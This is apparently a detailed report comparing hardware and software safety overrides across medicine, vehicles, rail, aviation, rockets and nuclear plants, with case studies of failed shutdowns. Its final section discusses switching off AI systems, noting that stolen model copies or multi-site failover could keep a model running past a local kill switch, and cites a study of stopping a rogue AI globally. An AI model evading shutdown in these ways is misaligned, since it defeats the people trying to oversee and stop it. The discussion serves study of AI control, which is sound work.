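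This incentive may be weaker in practice than it looks. Johner Institute advises manufacturers to develop all their software to class C because it considers leaving out detailed design or unit tests unprofessional. It also says that the FDA, the American regulator, expects companies to create the full set of documents whatever the risk, even if they don't have to submit all of them.

A second edition of IEC 62304 has been in preparation for years. The draft described in NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) has two levels instead of three classes. Level I roughly replaces class A, and level II replaces B and C. The committee then received almost 1,500 comments. In July 2026 Johner Institute expected another committee draft within weeks, a final draft no earlier than 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), updated in October, confirms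 that the new edition is still a draft that manufacturers can't use to claim conformity. The 2015 wording applies until the new edition is published.

### Radiotherapy machines

Radiotherapy has stricter rules about independence. IEC 60601-2-1 covers electron accelerators for treating patients, such as the Therac-25. Its first edition dates from 1981, before the Therac-25 accidents. The current edition, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), sets limits beyond which interlocks "prevent, interrupt or terminate irradiation". It allows computers to control the treatment settings and has new requirements for computer interfaces.

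American states regulate these machines too. Iowa's regulation, *Therapeutic radiation machines* (Iowa Legislature, 2026), refers to the IEC standard on several points and is detailed enough to compare with what went wrong on the Therac-25.

| Iowa's requirement | What happened with the Therac-25 |
|---|---|
| An interlock ensures that the machine emits only the selected type of radiation | At Tyler, the beam was set for X-rays and the turntable for electrons |
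| The beam can't start until the right filter or scattering foil is in place | At Yakima, the beam came on with the turntable in the alignment position |
| If a fault could raise the dose rate more than tenfold, a device must end the treatment before the excess dose passes 400 rads | Patients received up to about 25,000 rads |
| Staff may not treat anyone unless they can see the patient and talk with them | At Tyler, the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken |

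For machines made since July 1997, Iowa also requires two systems that measure the dose. Each must be able to stop the beam by itself, and a fault in one must not affect the other. They may share a part only if its failure stops the beam. The first system ends the treatment at the prescribed dose. If it fails, the second must stop the beam before the dose is more than 15% or 40 monitor units (the units in which the machine counts radiation) above the prescription. A timer ends the treatment if neither system has done so.

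The dose monitor of the Zap-X, a machine for treating tumours in the head and neck, contains two independently operated ionisation chambers, which are gas-filled detectors in the path of the beam (Weidlich, Bodduluri and colleagues, 2019, *Characterization of a Novel 3 Megavolt Linear Accelerator*). The machine delivers 1,500 monitor units a minute, or 25 a second, so if the first chamber failed to stop the beam, a second chamber with a margin of 40 units would have to stop it within 1.6 seconds. *Acceptance procedure for the linear accelerator component of the 1.5 T MRI‐linac* describes an accelerator, built into an MRI scanner, that also has two chambers and interrupts the beam if their readings differ too much.

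Two chambers of the same design could still fail together, for example if a very strong beam overwhelmed both, as happened with the Therac-25's detectors. A separate dose-rate limit and a timer help because neither depends on adding up the dose correctly.

Iowa clearly requires hardware for one control, an emergency switch in the treatment room that cuts all electrical power to the machine. The machine can't restart until someone resets the switch by hand. The operator must also have a separate way to stop treatment at the control panel. Any defect in the interlocks must stop the machine, but the regulation doesn't specify whether the interlocks consist of relays or software.

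### Cars that steer and brake by wire

ISO 26262 is the automotive version of IEC 61508. Engineers begin with a hazard, such as a car that accelerates by itself, and rate how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could cause harm, and how easily the driver could cope. These three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. A sudden loss of steering at motorway speed would typically be rated D.

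As in medical software, the rules are less strict when parts are independent. A designer may split an ASIL D requirement between two independent parts of the car and develop each to the rules for ASIL B. ISO 26262 distinguishes independence from "freedom from interference", which means only that a failure in one part can't spread to another. Two programs on one processor can be free from interference if memory protection keeps them apart, but they aren't independent if both would stop when the processor loses power.

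ISO 26262 doesn't call for a hardware override. It sets a target for random hardware faults, which for ASIL D is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. For software errors, it relies on development rules, as IEC 61508 does.

The United Nations vehicle regulations, which apply in Europe, Japan and many other countries but not in the United States, are more concrete. Regulation 13-H, on the brakes of passenger cars, requires a service brake, a secondary brake in case the service brake fails, and a parking brake. The three may share parts, but the driver must have at least two independent controls. The secondary brake can be the part of the service brake that still works after a failure, such as one of its two hydraulic circuits. In the basic test from 100 km/h, the service brake must stop the car within 70 m and the secondary brake within 168 m.

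The rules explicitly require hardware in the parking brake. Once the brake is applied, a "purely mechanical device" must keep its working parts locked. A car may use a button, a program and an electric motor to apply the brake, but the brake has to hold the car on a hill even with a flat battery. A common solution is a screw that the motor can turn but the force of the brake pads can't turn back.

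In an ordinary car, brake fluid connects the pedal to the wheels. Brake-by-wire replaces this connection in normal driving with a sensor on the pedal and a computer that controls the brake pressure. Mercedes-Benz introduced such a system, Sensotronic Brake Control, in 2001 and kept a hydraulic fallback. If the electronics failed, valves opened a path from the pedal to the front brakes, and the driver's foot supplied the pressure. The driver then had to push harder, and the car took a longer distance to stop. The driver's foot can't work brakes that have an electric motor at each wheel and no fluid, so their makers have to provide separate power supplies and control channels.

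Since an amendment in the mid-2000s, UN Regulation 79 has allowed steering without a mechanical connection between the steering wheel and the road wheels. According to its introduction, regulators used to require this connection, which, "if amply dimensioned, has been regarded as not being liable to failure". In other words, they accepted a single steel shaft without a backup because they trusted engineers to make it strong enough.

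The regulation specifies what the car must still be able to do after a fault, rather than requiring a steering shaft. For example, if the energy source for the steering signals fails, the driver must still be able to make at least 24 figure-of-eight manoeuvres at 10 km/h on reserve energy. The system must also warn the driver, and its manufacturer must explain the safety concept for the electronics to the approval authority.

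Infiniti's Q50, launched in 2013, was the first production car to steer by wire. It had three control units that checked one another, and it kept the steering column, with a clutch that normally disconnected it. If the electronics failed, the clutch closed and the driver steered mechanically. Tesla's Cybertruck, on sale in the United States since late 2023, and the steer-by-wire version of the Lexus RZ, announced for Europe in 2025, have no column as a mechanical backup. They rely on duplicated sensors, motors and power supplies.

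A driver can't trigger this kind of backup and shouldn't need to. The car has to detect the fault and switch over within a fraction of a second, because at 130 km/h it travels 36 m every second.

### Three ways to make a signal fail safe

Trains have a simpler safe state than cars because stopping a train is nearly always safer than letting it continue. A signalling system can therefore respond to almost any uncertainty by showing a red light.

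EN 50129, the European standard for electronic signalling, requires systems at its two highest integrity levels to remain safe after any single random hardware fault. It allows three ways of achieving this, which designers may combine.

| Method | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent fail-safety | One component does the job, and none of its credible failures is dangerous | A signalling relay that gravity opens when the current stops |
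| Composite fail-safety | At least two independent items must agree before the system permits anything that could be dangerous | Three computers, of which two must agree to a green light |
| Reactive fail-safety | One item does the job, and an independent check detects a dangerous fault and quickly forces a safe state | A computer that attaches a check code to every value, and a separate circuit that withdraws permission if a code is wrong |

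Inherent fail-safety depends on physics. In a traditional British signalling relay, the coil lifts a weighted arm, which falls if the current stops. One side of each critical contact is made of carbon, which doesn't weld to metal.

The other two methods depend on how quickly a fault is detected. In a composite system, a fault in one computer must be detected before a second, matching fault is likely. In a reactive system, a wrong output persists until the check catches it. If the check takes half a second, a train at 160 km/h travels 22 m on a false permission. The designer has to show that this distance is too short to matter. The railway authorities in Paris accepted a reactive design for the busy RER A line. The system, SACEM, controls trains using a single processor with coded arithmetic and entered service in 1989.

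These methods made it possible to replace relays with computers in interlockings, the installations that keep signallers from setting conflicting routes. An interlocking lets a signal turn green only if the points ahead are locked and the track is not reserved for another train. In 1978 Gothenburg in Sweden got one of the first computer-based interlockings, which required matching outputs from two differently written programs. British Rail opened its first Solid State Interlocking at Leamington Spa in 1985. It had three processors, and if one produced a different output from the others, those two could blow its fuse and keep running. All three ran the same program, so of the two designs only the Swedish one offered some protection against programming mistakes.

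Relay interlockings had systematic faults too. In December 1988 a technician rewiring the signals near Clapham Junction in London left an old wire connected at one end. The bare end touched a terminal and fed current to a relay that should have switched off, so a signal failed to turn red behind a stationary train. Another train hit the stationary one, and 35 people died. The relay worked correctly, but it was designed to fail safely only when current stopped, so it could not guard against current from the wrong source.

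EN 50129 doesn't require any of this equipment to be relays, but EU rules for the trains themselves require the brakes on every vehicle to apply if the line carrying the brake command breaks. In the classic air brake, that line is a pipe of compressed air. The driver, an automatic protection system or a burst hose can stop the train by letting the air out. No computer can keep the brakes off once the pressure has gone, although a program may control when a valve opens to release the air.

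### Airliners without cables

Large aircraft must meet section 25.1309 of the airworthiness rules, which has similar American and European versions. A catastrophic failure, which would normally destroy the aircraft and kill most of the people on board, must be "extremely improbable". Under the accompanying guidance, this means about one in a billion flight hours. The European rule also requires that such a failure "does not result from a single failure", and the American rule has included an equivalent condition since 2024.

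The figure of one in a billion came from accident statistics. Regulators wanted system failures to cause no more than about one serious accident in ten million hours. They assumed that an airliner might have about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and allowed each a hundredth of that rate.

The rule against single failures applies however improbable the failure is, so a designer can't justify relying on one flight computer by calculating that it fails once in ten billion hours. The rule doesn't mention hardware backups, and Butler and Finelli showed that testing can't demonstrate such a low failure rate for software. Aircraft makers have therefore combined strict software development with computers of different designs.

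The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, was the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire controls. The pilots move a small stick, and computers translate the movement into commands to the control surfaces. Two computers of one type control the elevators and ailerons, and three of another type control the spoilers and can take over the elevators. The two types have different manufacturers and processors. Each computer has one channel that issues commands and another that monitors it, and the two channels run separately written software. A single programming mistake is therefore unlikely to disable all five computers.

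The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers. Each contains three processors of different makes, with programs produced by different compilers. Boeing considered having separate teams write the software but settled on a single source program. Using different processors and compilers protects against a flaw in one of them, but a mistake in the source program would affect all nine processors. The 777's simpler secondary control laws, described earlier, give some protection against such a mistake.

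Mechanical backup shrank as confidence in these arrangements grew.

| Aircraft | Entered service | What remains if the main flight computers fail |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus A320 | 1988 | Mechanical control of the rudder and the horizontal stabiliser |
| Boeing 777 | 1995 | Cables to the stabiliser and one pair of spoilers, plus a direct electrical mode |
| Airbus A340-600 | 2002 | Mechanical control of the stabiliser, and a separate electrical unit for the rudder |
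| Airbus A380 | 2007 | A separate electrical backup, with no mechanical link from the cockpit |

With the A320's mechanical controls, the pedals and a trim wheel, pilots can keep the aircraft roughly level and on course while they try to restart the computers, but precise flying is difficult. Because these controls did so little, Airbus could replace them with an electrical unit that did the same job, provided that the unit had its own sensors and power supply. The newer backup is lighter and easier to fly with, but it needs electricity, while the A320's pedals need only hydraulic pressure.

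If one computer fails, another takes over, usually automatically, and the pilots may notice only a message. They can also turn off individual computers from the cockpit, including a faulty one that the monitors have missed.

### Destroying a rocket in flight

A flight termination system stops a rocket that leaves its planned course from reaching people. Depending on the vehicle, it either shuts down the engines or fires explosive charges that break open the fuel tanks. It has to work when guidance has failed, so the established American standards require it to operate independently of the rocket's other systems. It typically has its own batteries, wiring and electronics in duplicate, and sharing a component with the rest of the vehicle requires special justification.

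For decades, safety officers at the launch site decided whether to end a rocket's flight. They tracked the rocket by radar and signals from on board, and compared its path with lines on a map. If the rocket was about to cross a line, an officer sent a coded radio command to receivers on board. The rocket's own computer was not involved and could not block the command.

Part 450 of the American launch regulations, in force since 2021, allows but does not require a human to make flight safety decisions. Its definition of a flight safety system includes the sentence "A human can be a part of a flight safety system". The type of system an operator needs depends on the harm a failure could do. Regulators assume that a particular failure has happened and estimate the average number of people outside the controlled area it would injure or kill. If that number is above 0.01, or one casualty per 100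 such failures, the rocket needs a highly reliable system. If it is between 0.001 and 0.01, a system that meets less demanding rules is enough.

"Highly reliable" means a design reliability of 0.999 with 95% confidence. By the same reasoning as for reactor software, showing this by testing alone would take about 3,000 successful trials in a row. Operators cannot launch that many rockets as tests, so they rely on duplicated equipment, analysis and component tests.

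SpaceX's Falcon 9 first used an autonomous system operationally on a cargo flight to the International Space Station in February 2017. In such a system, computers separate from the guidance computer calculate the rocket's position from satellite navigation and motion sensors. These computers compare the position with boundaries and rules that staff loaded before launch, and fire the charges if the rocket breaks a rule.

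One argument for an on-board system is speed. A rocket at 2 km/s travels 6 km in the three seconds a person takes to recognise a problem and respond. An on-board system also saves the cost of radars and radio transmitters along the route, and it doesn't depend on a link to the ground. In May 2017, the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron was going normally when safety officers lost the rocket's tracking data because a contractor had set up ground equipment incorrectly. They followed the rules and terminated the flight.

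In an autonomous flight termination system, software controls when the rocket is destroyed, so an error in the boundaries loaded into it could destroy a healthy rocket or let a dangerous one keep flying. The explosive charges can also do too little damage. On the first flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the system correctly fired its charges after the rocket lost control, and they exploded, but the vehicle took about 40 seconds to break up. SpaceX redesigned the physical part of the system before the next flight.

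### How the fields compare

Every field in the table below requires some independence except general medical software, where independence is optional but puts the software in a lower safety class. No field requires the whole chain of protection, from sensor to actuator, to be free of software. Where rules require hardware, they usually require it only for the part that a person presses or the part that finally holds, cuts or releases something. British reactors come closest to an exception, but their hardwired systems result from the regulator's assessment of each design.

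| Field | Is an independent safeguard required? | Must it be hardware? | Who or what can trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical software | No, but one can lower the software's class | No; until 2015, only hardware could lower the class | The external device, a second computer or a user |
| Radiotherapy machines (Iowa's rules) | Yes, two dose monitors that can each stop the beam | The emergency switch must cut the power; the rest is open | Monitors, timer, interlocks, operator |
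| Cars | Yes for brakes, with two independent controls; steering must keep working after specified faults | Only the parking brake's lock | The driver for brakes; the car itself for steering backups |
| Railway signalling | Yes, unless a component can fail only safely | No, though a broken brake line must stop the train | The signalling system, signaller or driver |
| Large aircraft | In effect, because no single failure may be catastrophic | No | Flight computers or pilots |
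| Rockets | Yes, above a set level of danger to the public | The charges or engine cut-off are physical, but software may decide | A safety officer or an on-board computer |
| Machinery | The emergency stop must override all other functions | The button, but not the logic | Anyone at the button; interlocks trigger other safety stops |
| Process plants | Yes, as far as the safety system's integrity requires | No, and plants can opt out of a stop button that avoids the computer | The safety system or operators |
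| Reactors | Yes, including protection against shared design errors | Not in the United States; new British designs include a hardwired system | The protection systems or operators |

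## How hardware overrides fail, and when stopping is dangerous

A hardware override can wear out, require more strength than its operator has, or make an emergency worse. Workers sometimes disable an override because it slows them down. Some equipment has no safe way to stop, so its override has to put something else in control.

### The breakers at Salem

Salem 1, a Westinghouse reactor in New Jersey, had two trip breakers in series in the power supply that held up its control rods. Opening either one would drop the rods. On 22 February 1983, during a start-up at 20% power, the water in the steam generators fell too low and the protection system signalled a trip, but neither breaker opened. About three seconds later the operators, who had seen the water level falling, tripped the reactor by hand.

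Nobody realised that the automatic trip had failed, and staff restarted the reactor. On 25 February, both breakers failed again with the reactor at 12% power, and the operators tripped it 25 seconds later, according to NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*. An NRC staff paper, *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem*, describes this as the first time an American commercial reactor had failed to trip automatically on a valid signal.

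The manual trips worked because each breaker had two devices that could open it, and the automatic signal reached only one of them.

| | Undervoltage device | Shunt coil |
|---|---|---|
| How it opens the breaker | Releases a latch when its current stops | Trips the breaker when current flows |
| Effect of losing its own power | The reactor trips | The coil can't work |
| Signals that reached it | Automatic and manual | Manual only |
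| What happened at Salem | The latch stuck | It opened the breaker |

The shunt coil shut the reactor down both times, although it would not have worked in a power cut and the plant's safety analysis did not rely on it. The undervoltage device was safer by the usual reasoning, because it would trip the reactor if a wire broke or the power failed, but that design does not protect against friction.

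Dircks (1983), in *Salem Restart Status Report*, lists wear, dirt and poor lubrication among the likely causes. The plant had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers since installing them. There had been warnings at Salem's second reactor, where one breaker failed in a test in August 1982 and another in a real trip in January 1983. Staff then cleaned and lubricated the devices on the first reactor's breakers, but their paperwork classed the job as unrelated to safety, and they didn't follow Westinghouse's latest instructions. *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* adds that single breakers of this type had failed before. Having two breakers gave little protection against this part sticking, because the breakers were identical and the part had been neglected in both.

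The reactor was at low power and suffered no damage. NRC analysts later estimated that, with both breakers out of action, the two events together had about a 1 in 220 chance of damaging the core. They assumed that operators would fail to trip the reactor by hand one time in ten. The NRC fined the plant's owners $850,000, its largest fine up to then, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*.

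### The rule that followed

In July 1983 the regulator ordered the simplest repair, sending the automatic signal to the shunt coil as well. NRC's *Issue 75* lists this among the changes for reactors made by Westinghouse and by Babcock & Wilcox. The broader rule, 10 CFR 50.62, came in June 1984. It covers an "anticipated transient without scram", a disturbance that engineers expect during a plant's life, followed by a failure to trip.

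The NRC's rule, *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, sets different requirements for different makes of reactor. Pressurised water reactors from Combustion Engineering and from Babcock & Wilcox must have a second trip system that differs from the first all the way from the sensors' output to the point where it cuts the rods' power. Boiling water reactors need a second way of inserting their rods. Westinghouse reactors such as Salem need only separate equipment that starts the emergency water supply to the steam generators and stops the turbine, so that the plant can better withstand a failed trip.

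At a meeting recorded by the NRC, W. Kerr asked how adding a different trip system to Westinghouse reactors would solve a problem that the agency's own task force had blamed on poor maintenance and poor management. The shunt coil is a partial answer, since it worked differently from the first device and succeeded when that device failed. But a crew that neglects one device may well neglect the other. Regulators and industry had argued about the problem since the 1960s, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* criticises the rule on the grounds that other measures had already reduced the danger by 1984.

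### The cut-out switches on the 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, the override worked but left the pilots with a control they could not move. A motor tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to raise or lower the aircraft's nose. Pilots can make this adjustment, called trimming, with electric thumb switches or by turning a large wheel beside their seats. A program called MCAS could also run the motor, lowering the nose when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The original version relied on one sensor at a time.

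After that program contributed to a crash in Indonesia in October 2018, regulators told pilots to stop any such movement with two cut-out switches, which disconnected the motor. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used the switches on 10 March 2019. The times below come from the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau of Ethiopia's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019). A lower setting pushes the nose further down.

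| Time | Event | Stabiliser setting |
|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | Automatic trim lowers the nose for nine seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 05:40:12 | The pilots trim up electrically | Up to 2.4 |
| 05:40:20 | Automatic trim lowers the nose again | Down to 0.4 |
| 05:40:28 | The pilots trim up electrically | Up to 2.3 |
| 05:40:35 | The first officer calls for the cut-out switches, and the captain agrees | 2.3 |
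| 05:40:41 | The computer commands nose-down trim a third time, but the stabiliser doesn't respond | 2.3 |
| 05:41:54 | The first officer reports that manual trim isn't working | Between 2.3 and 2.1 |
| 05:43:11 | Two brief electric inputs raise the nose | 2.1 to 2.3 |
| 05:43:20 | Automatic trim lowers the nose for about five seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 |

The cut-out blocked the third automatic command, but the pilots still had to pull hard on their control columns and couldn't turn the trim wheel to relieve the load. The electric trim movements at the end were possible only if someone had switched the motor back on, which would also have restored the automatic trim. The aircraft dived into a field, killing all 157 people on board.

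Air pressure on the tail, which grows with the square of the speed, made the wheel hard to turn. After the cut-out, the aircraft accelerated from about 305 to 340 knots, which raised that pressure by about a quarter. A post on a pilots' forum, *Ethiopian interim report on Max 737*, quotes rig tests at 340 knots in which nobody could turn the wheel with one hand when the stabiliser was 1.5 units out of position. On the real flight, the stabiliser was 2.5 units out, more than the rig could reproduce.

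Investigators disagreed about how much responsibility the crew bore. AIN (2023) reports that France's accident investigators faulted the crew for using too little electric trim after the automatic movements and for leaving the thrust high. The Ethiopian final report, in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, criticised Boeing for not giving crews procedures for the program. Both criticisms point to the same weakness in the override, which stopped the stabiliser wherever it was. It fully protected the aircraft only if the pilots had first trimmed the nose up and kept the speed down while several alarms were sounding.

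### A software repair for a hardware problem

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) left the switches as they were and required new software that compares two sensors and turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle gets too steep, and it can't move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the column alone. The directive also changed the emergency checklists, and the regulators concluded that pilots needed simulator training.

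Many people who commented on the draft wanted the switches of the older 737s back. On those aircraft, one switch disconnected automatic trim and the other disconnected the pilots' electric trim, so a crew could stop the program and still use the thumb switches. On the MAX, either switch disconnects both. The FAA replied that the new software would turn itself off after a fault, leaving the thumb switches available, and that the old checklists called for both switches anyway. The older design would therefore have helped only a crew that departed from the checklist, or one whose airline had a better checklist.

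The FAA measured the strength of a range of men and women and tested the manual wheel in flight. It found the forces needed to turn the wheel acceptable, even with the stabiliser further out of position than any failure of the new software could put it. That conclusion depends on the software's limits. The wheel was meant, before 2019, to protect the aircraft from the program, but it now depends on the program to keep the stabiliser within the range where the wheel is usable.

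### The shutdown at Chernobyl

At Chernobyl, the emergency shutdown increased the power in part of the reactor because of the design of the control rods. Each rod had a section that absorbed neutrons and, below it, a section of graphite. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with a little over a metre of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Because water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, the chain reaction there grew stronger before the absorbing section arrived.

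On most days this hardly mattered, because the absorbers entering at the top outweighed the effect at the bottom. Chan and Dastur (1989), in *The Sensitivity of Positive Scram Reactivity to Neutronic Decoupling in the RBMK-1000*, calculated that the shutdown reduced the reaction from the start if neutrons were most plentiful in the middle of the core, but at first increased it if they were scarce there and plentiful towards the top and bottom. Operators had no reason to suspect that the stop button's initial effect depended on the state of the reactor.

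On 26 April 1986, nearly all the control rods at Chernobyl's reactor 4 were out of the core. According to Nuclear Engineering International, an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button at 01:23:40, and three seconds later alarms showed that the power was rising too fast. The rods travelled at about 0.4 metres a second, so by then they had moved about 1.2 metres, roughly the depth of the water below their graphite sections. The log for 01:24 records severe shocks and rods that had stopped before reaching the bottom.

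Specialists have disagreed about what started the surge. One explanation is that the cooling pumps were slowing down and water began to boil at the bottom of the core. Steam strengthened the reaction in this type of reactor, so boiling could cause more boiling. The other explanation is that the rods started the surge. Under either explanation, the shutdown added to the reaction at a very dangerous moment.

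This was a systematic fault in hardware, present in every reactor of the type. Tests at one of them, at Ignalina in Lithuania, had revealed the effect in 1983, but the designers had not corrected it. After the accident, engineers changed the rods to remove the water below the graphite and required operators to keep more rods in the core. They shortened the time for full insertion from about 18 seconds to 12 and added a faster set of rods that takes about 2.5 seconds. They also added fixed absorbers and changed the fuel so that steam would strengthen the reaction less.

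### Equipment that has to keep running

Even a perfect off switch would be dangerous on a ventilator that breathes for a paralysed patient, because the brain can suffer damage within minutes without oxygen. If the machine fails, a valve opens to let in air from the room, but that helps only a patient who can still breathe. For other patients, a nurse has to pump air into the lungs by squeezing a bag. Besides a way to disconnect the machine, the override therefore needs an alarm, a bag within reach of the bed and somebody trained to use it.

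A power grid has no harmless off state either, because hospitals, water pumps and railways depend on it. Its operators must keep supply and demand equal from second to second. In Britain the grid runs at a frequency of 50 cycles a second, which falls when demand exceeds supply. If it falls too far, power stations disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. Relays therefore cut off some customers automatically to keep the rest supplied.

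On 9 August 2019 lightning struck a line in England, and two large power stations lost output almost at once. The frequency fell to 48.8 cycles a second, and relays disconnected about 1.1 million customers, roughly 5% of demand. The grid recovered, and those customers had power again within an hour. But other relays had contributed to the shortage. Many small generators have a relay that disconnects them if they are cut off from the main grid. The disturbance triggered some of these relays while their generators were still connected, so the grid lost power it needed.

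The simple controller in a Simplex system, a nurse's resuscitation bag and a grid's load-shedding relays all have to take over while recovery is still possible. When the crew of flight 302 turned to the manual trim wheel, the stabiliser was badly out of position and the speed was already high.

### Guards that workers bypass

Workers can defeat an interlock with a spare key, a magnet or a piece of tape. In 2006 the German accident insurers' association, now part of DGUV, published a survey of safety specialists in industry, who estimated that people bypassed about 37% of the guards on metalworking machines, permanently or some of the time. The survey linked about a quarter of accidents on such machines to bypassing. These figures are estimates, not counts, but they are far too high to blame on a few reckless workers.

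Workers bypassed guards and interlocks mostly for practical reasons. A closed guard can hide the tool from someone setting up a job. An interlock that stops the whole machine can make it impossible to find a fault that appears only when the machine is moving. Workers also bypassed guards to save time or avoid repeated interruptions, and some managers tolerated it.

Part of the remedy is to make interlocks harder to bypass. ISO 14119, the international standard on interlocks for guards, describes hidden mountings, screws that ordinary tools can't undo, and switches that respond only to a matching coded part. Its 2013 edition also includes a method for assessing why someone might want to defeat a guard. For each task, the designer asks whether a worker can do it with the guard in place and what the worker would gain by removing it. If the machine needs adjustment while it runs, the designer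 can provide a slow mode in which it moves only while someone holds down a control. This removes the main reason for bypassing the interlock, whereas workers may just find a cleverer way around a stronger lock.

Bypassing also undermines the usual reliability calculation. Suppose an interlock fails on one demand in 1,000, but workers disable it for 10% of the machine's running time. It is then unavailable on about one demand in ten, and a more reliable switch would make almost no difference.

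### Missed stops and needless stops

Many bypasses begin with a safeguard that stops a machine too often. A needless stop can also do direct harm, as it did when the generator relays disconnected in 2019. Other needless stops may only cost money, as when someone accidentally presses a data centre's emergency power button. But making a safeguard less sensitive makes it more likely to miss a real emergency.

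Several channels with a voting rule can improve this trade-off. The shutdown channel in the process-plant calculation has a dangerous failure rate λ of 2×10⁻⁶ per hour and a test interval T of one year, so λT is about 0.0175. Suppose each channel also gives s = 0.1 false signals a year, and that staff notice and repair each one in one day, so the repair time r is 1/365 of a year.

| What stops the equipment | Chance of missing an emergency | Rate of needless stops |
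|---|---|---|
| A single channel | λT/2, or 1 in 114 | s, or once in 10 years |
| Either of two channels | (λT)²/3, or 1 in 9,800 | 2s, or once in 5 years |
| Both of two channels | λT, or 1 in 57 | 2s²r, or once in 18,000 years |
| Any two of three channels | (λT)², or 1 in 3,300 | 6s²r, or once in 6,000 years |

If either of two channels can stop the equipment, the protection misses an emergency only when both have failed, but there are twice as many sources of false signals. If both channels must agree, a false signal does nothing unless the other channel also gives one during the day of repair, but a single dead channel disables the protection. If two of three channels must agree, any one can fail in either way without causing a missed or needless stop. Any of three pairs of dead channels would still disable the protection, so it is three times as likely to miss an emergency as when either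 of two channels can stop the equipment. All the formulas assume that channels fail independently, and shared causes would make most of the very small figures larger.

The right choice depends on how bad each mistake is. If real emergencies occur once in ten years, changing from a single channel to two, either of which can trigger a stop, prevents about 0.00087 missed emergencies a year and adds 0.1 needless stops. The change is worthwhile only if a missed emergency does more than about 115 times as much harm as a needless stop, which is easily true for a vessel that could explode but may not be for a machine that occasionally ruins a part.

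The 737 MAX shows that the right voting rule depends on which state is safe. The new software lets MCAS act only if two sensors roughly agree. The British Airline Pilots Association and families of the Ethiopian victims were among those who wanted three sensors, so that MCAS could outvote a faulty one and keep working. The FAA answered that the aircraft can fly and land safely without MCAS, so turning it off is an acceptable response when the sensors disagree. If the aircraft needed MCAS at all times, two sensors would not be enough.

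### Testing a safeguard that rarely acts

People soon notice a fault in equipment they use every day, but a safeguard can stay broken for years without anyone knowing. The FAA rejected daily tests of MCAS because the system's sensors, computers and wiring are used on every flight. The cut-out switches are not used on every flight, and new maintenance tasks include periodic checks that they work.

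A test can also miss the fault it is meant to find. At Salem, the manual trip operated the undervoltage device and the shunt coil together. If staff had tested a breaker with that control, the shunt coil would have opened the breaker even if a latch was stuck, hiding the fault. After the failures, the NRC required plants to test the trip devices separately and to test equipment after maintenance before relying on it again.

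Real shutdowns also serve as tests if somebody examines the records. A computer printout at Salem showed that the breakers had failed on 22 February, but staff didn't recognise this until 26 February, after the second failure and questions from NRC inspectors. Plants now have to analyse an unplanned shutdown before they restart.

At the failure rate used above, monthly tests would cut a single channel's chance of missing an emergency from 1 in 114 to about 1 in 1,400, but each test also wears the equipment. Dircks thought wear from frequent use was the most probable cause of the Salem failures, and that the lack of lubrication made it worse. The regulator therefore told the plant's owner to work out how many operations a breaker could withstand and to replace parts before they reached that number.

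Both Salem breakers had opened correctly on 20 February, two days before they failed, so a test that checked only whether they opened would have given no warning. Measuring the force needed to open them might have given one. Westinghouse expected a new breaker to need at most 31 ounces. When a laboratory measured six of Salem's breakers in March 1983, five needed 28 to 30 ounces and the sixth needed 38.

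## Switching off AI systems

An AI model is a large file of numbers that does nothing until a computer runs it. The biggest models need many specialised chips in data centres, so whoever controls the building can stop them by cutting the power. But the same file will run on suitable chips anywhere, and a copy could end up with a thief, with a hostile government or on servers that nobody knows are running it. Some recent proposals would therefore build off-switches into the chips, and others would legally require companies to be able to stop their models.

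### The button in the server room

Many American server rooms have a button near the exit that cuts the power to all the computers. The rule behind it is Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, a model code that most American states adopt. It calls for a way to disconnect the computers, and a similar way to stop the room's own air conditioning and close its fire dampers. The main purpose is to protect firefighters, who might otherwise spray water on live equipment. The button also has to cut off the backup batteries, because servers that lose only mains power keep running, first on batteries and then on generators.

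An owner can do without the button by following the ordinary wiring rules instead of Article 645, which allows more convenient wiring in rooms that meet its conditions, which include having the button. Recent editions also exempt critical data centres that have an approved shutdown procedure, qualified staff always on hand, and suitable fire detection and suppression.

Data centre owners have good reason to avoid emergency power-off buttons. People have pressed them by accident, in most accounts while trying to open the door, and a cover over the button only partly solves the problem. In April 2007, a contractor deliberately pressed one at the data centre of California's grid operator, cutting its computers off from the electricity market for a time.

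If the button is wired directly to the circuit breakers, no program on the servers can bypass or alter it, so it meets two of Anderson's conditions. But it cuts power to only one room. Large online services usually run at several sites, and when one fails, in a fire for example, software sends its work to the others. A model deployed this way would keep running after someone cut the power at one site.

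### Easy in one building, hard everywhere

For *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall asked several researchers in September 2026 about switching off AI systems. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation called a local cut-off "probably technically trivial", because someone can unplug a cable. Vermeer thought local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far, but that global ones would be almost impossible. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, said that a factory can have one big switch, but that one for AI is still more of an aspiration.

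In a paper on the worst case, Vermeer examined ways to stop a rogue AI everywhere at once. One option was to detonate a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere so that its electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics. The pulse's effect on modern equipment is uncertain, and the explosion might start a nuclear war. Another option was to shut down the internet, which would disrupt essential services and probably wouldn't work fully, because the internet has many alternative routes.

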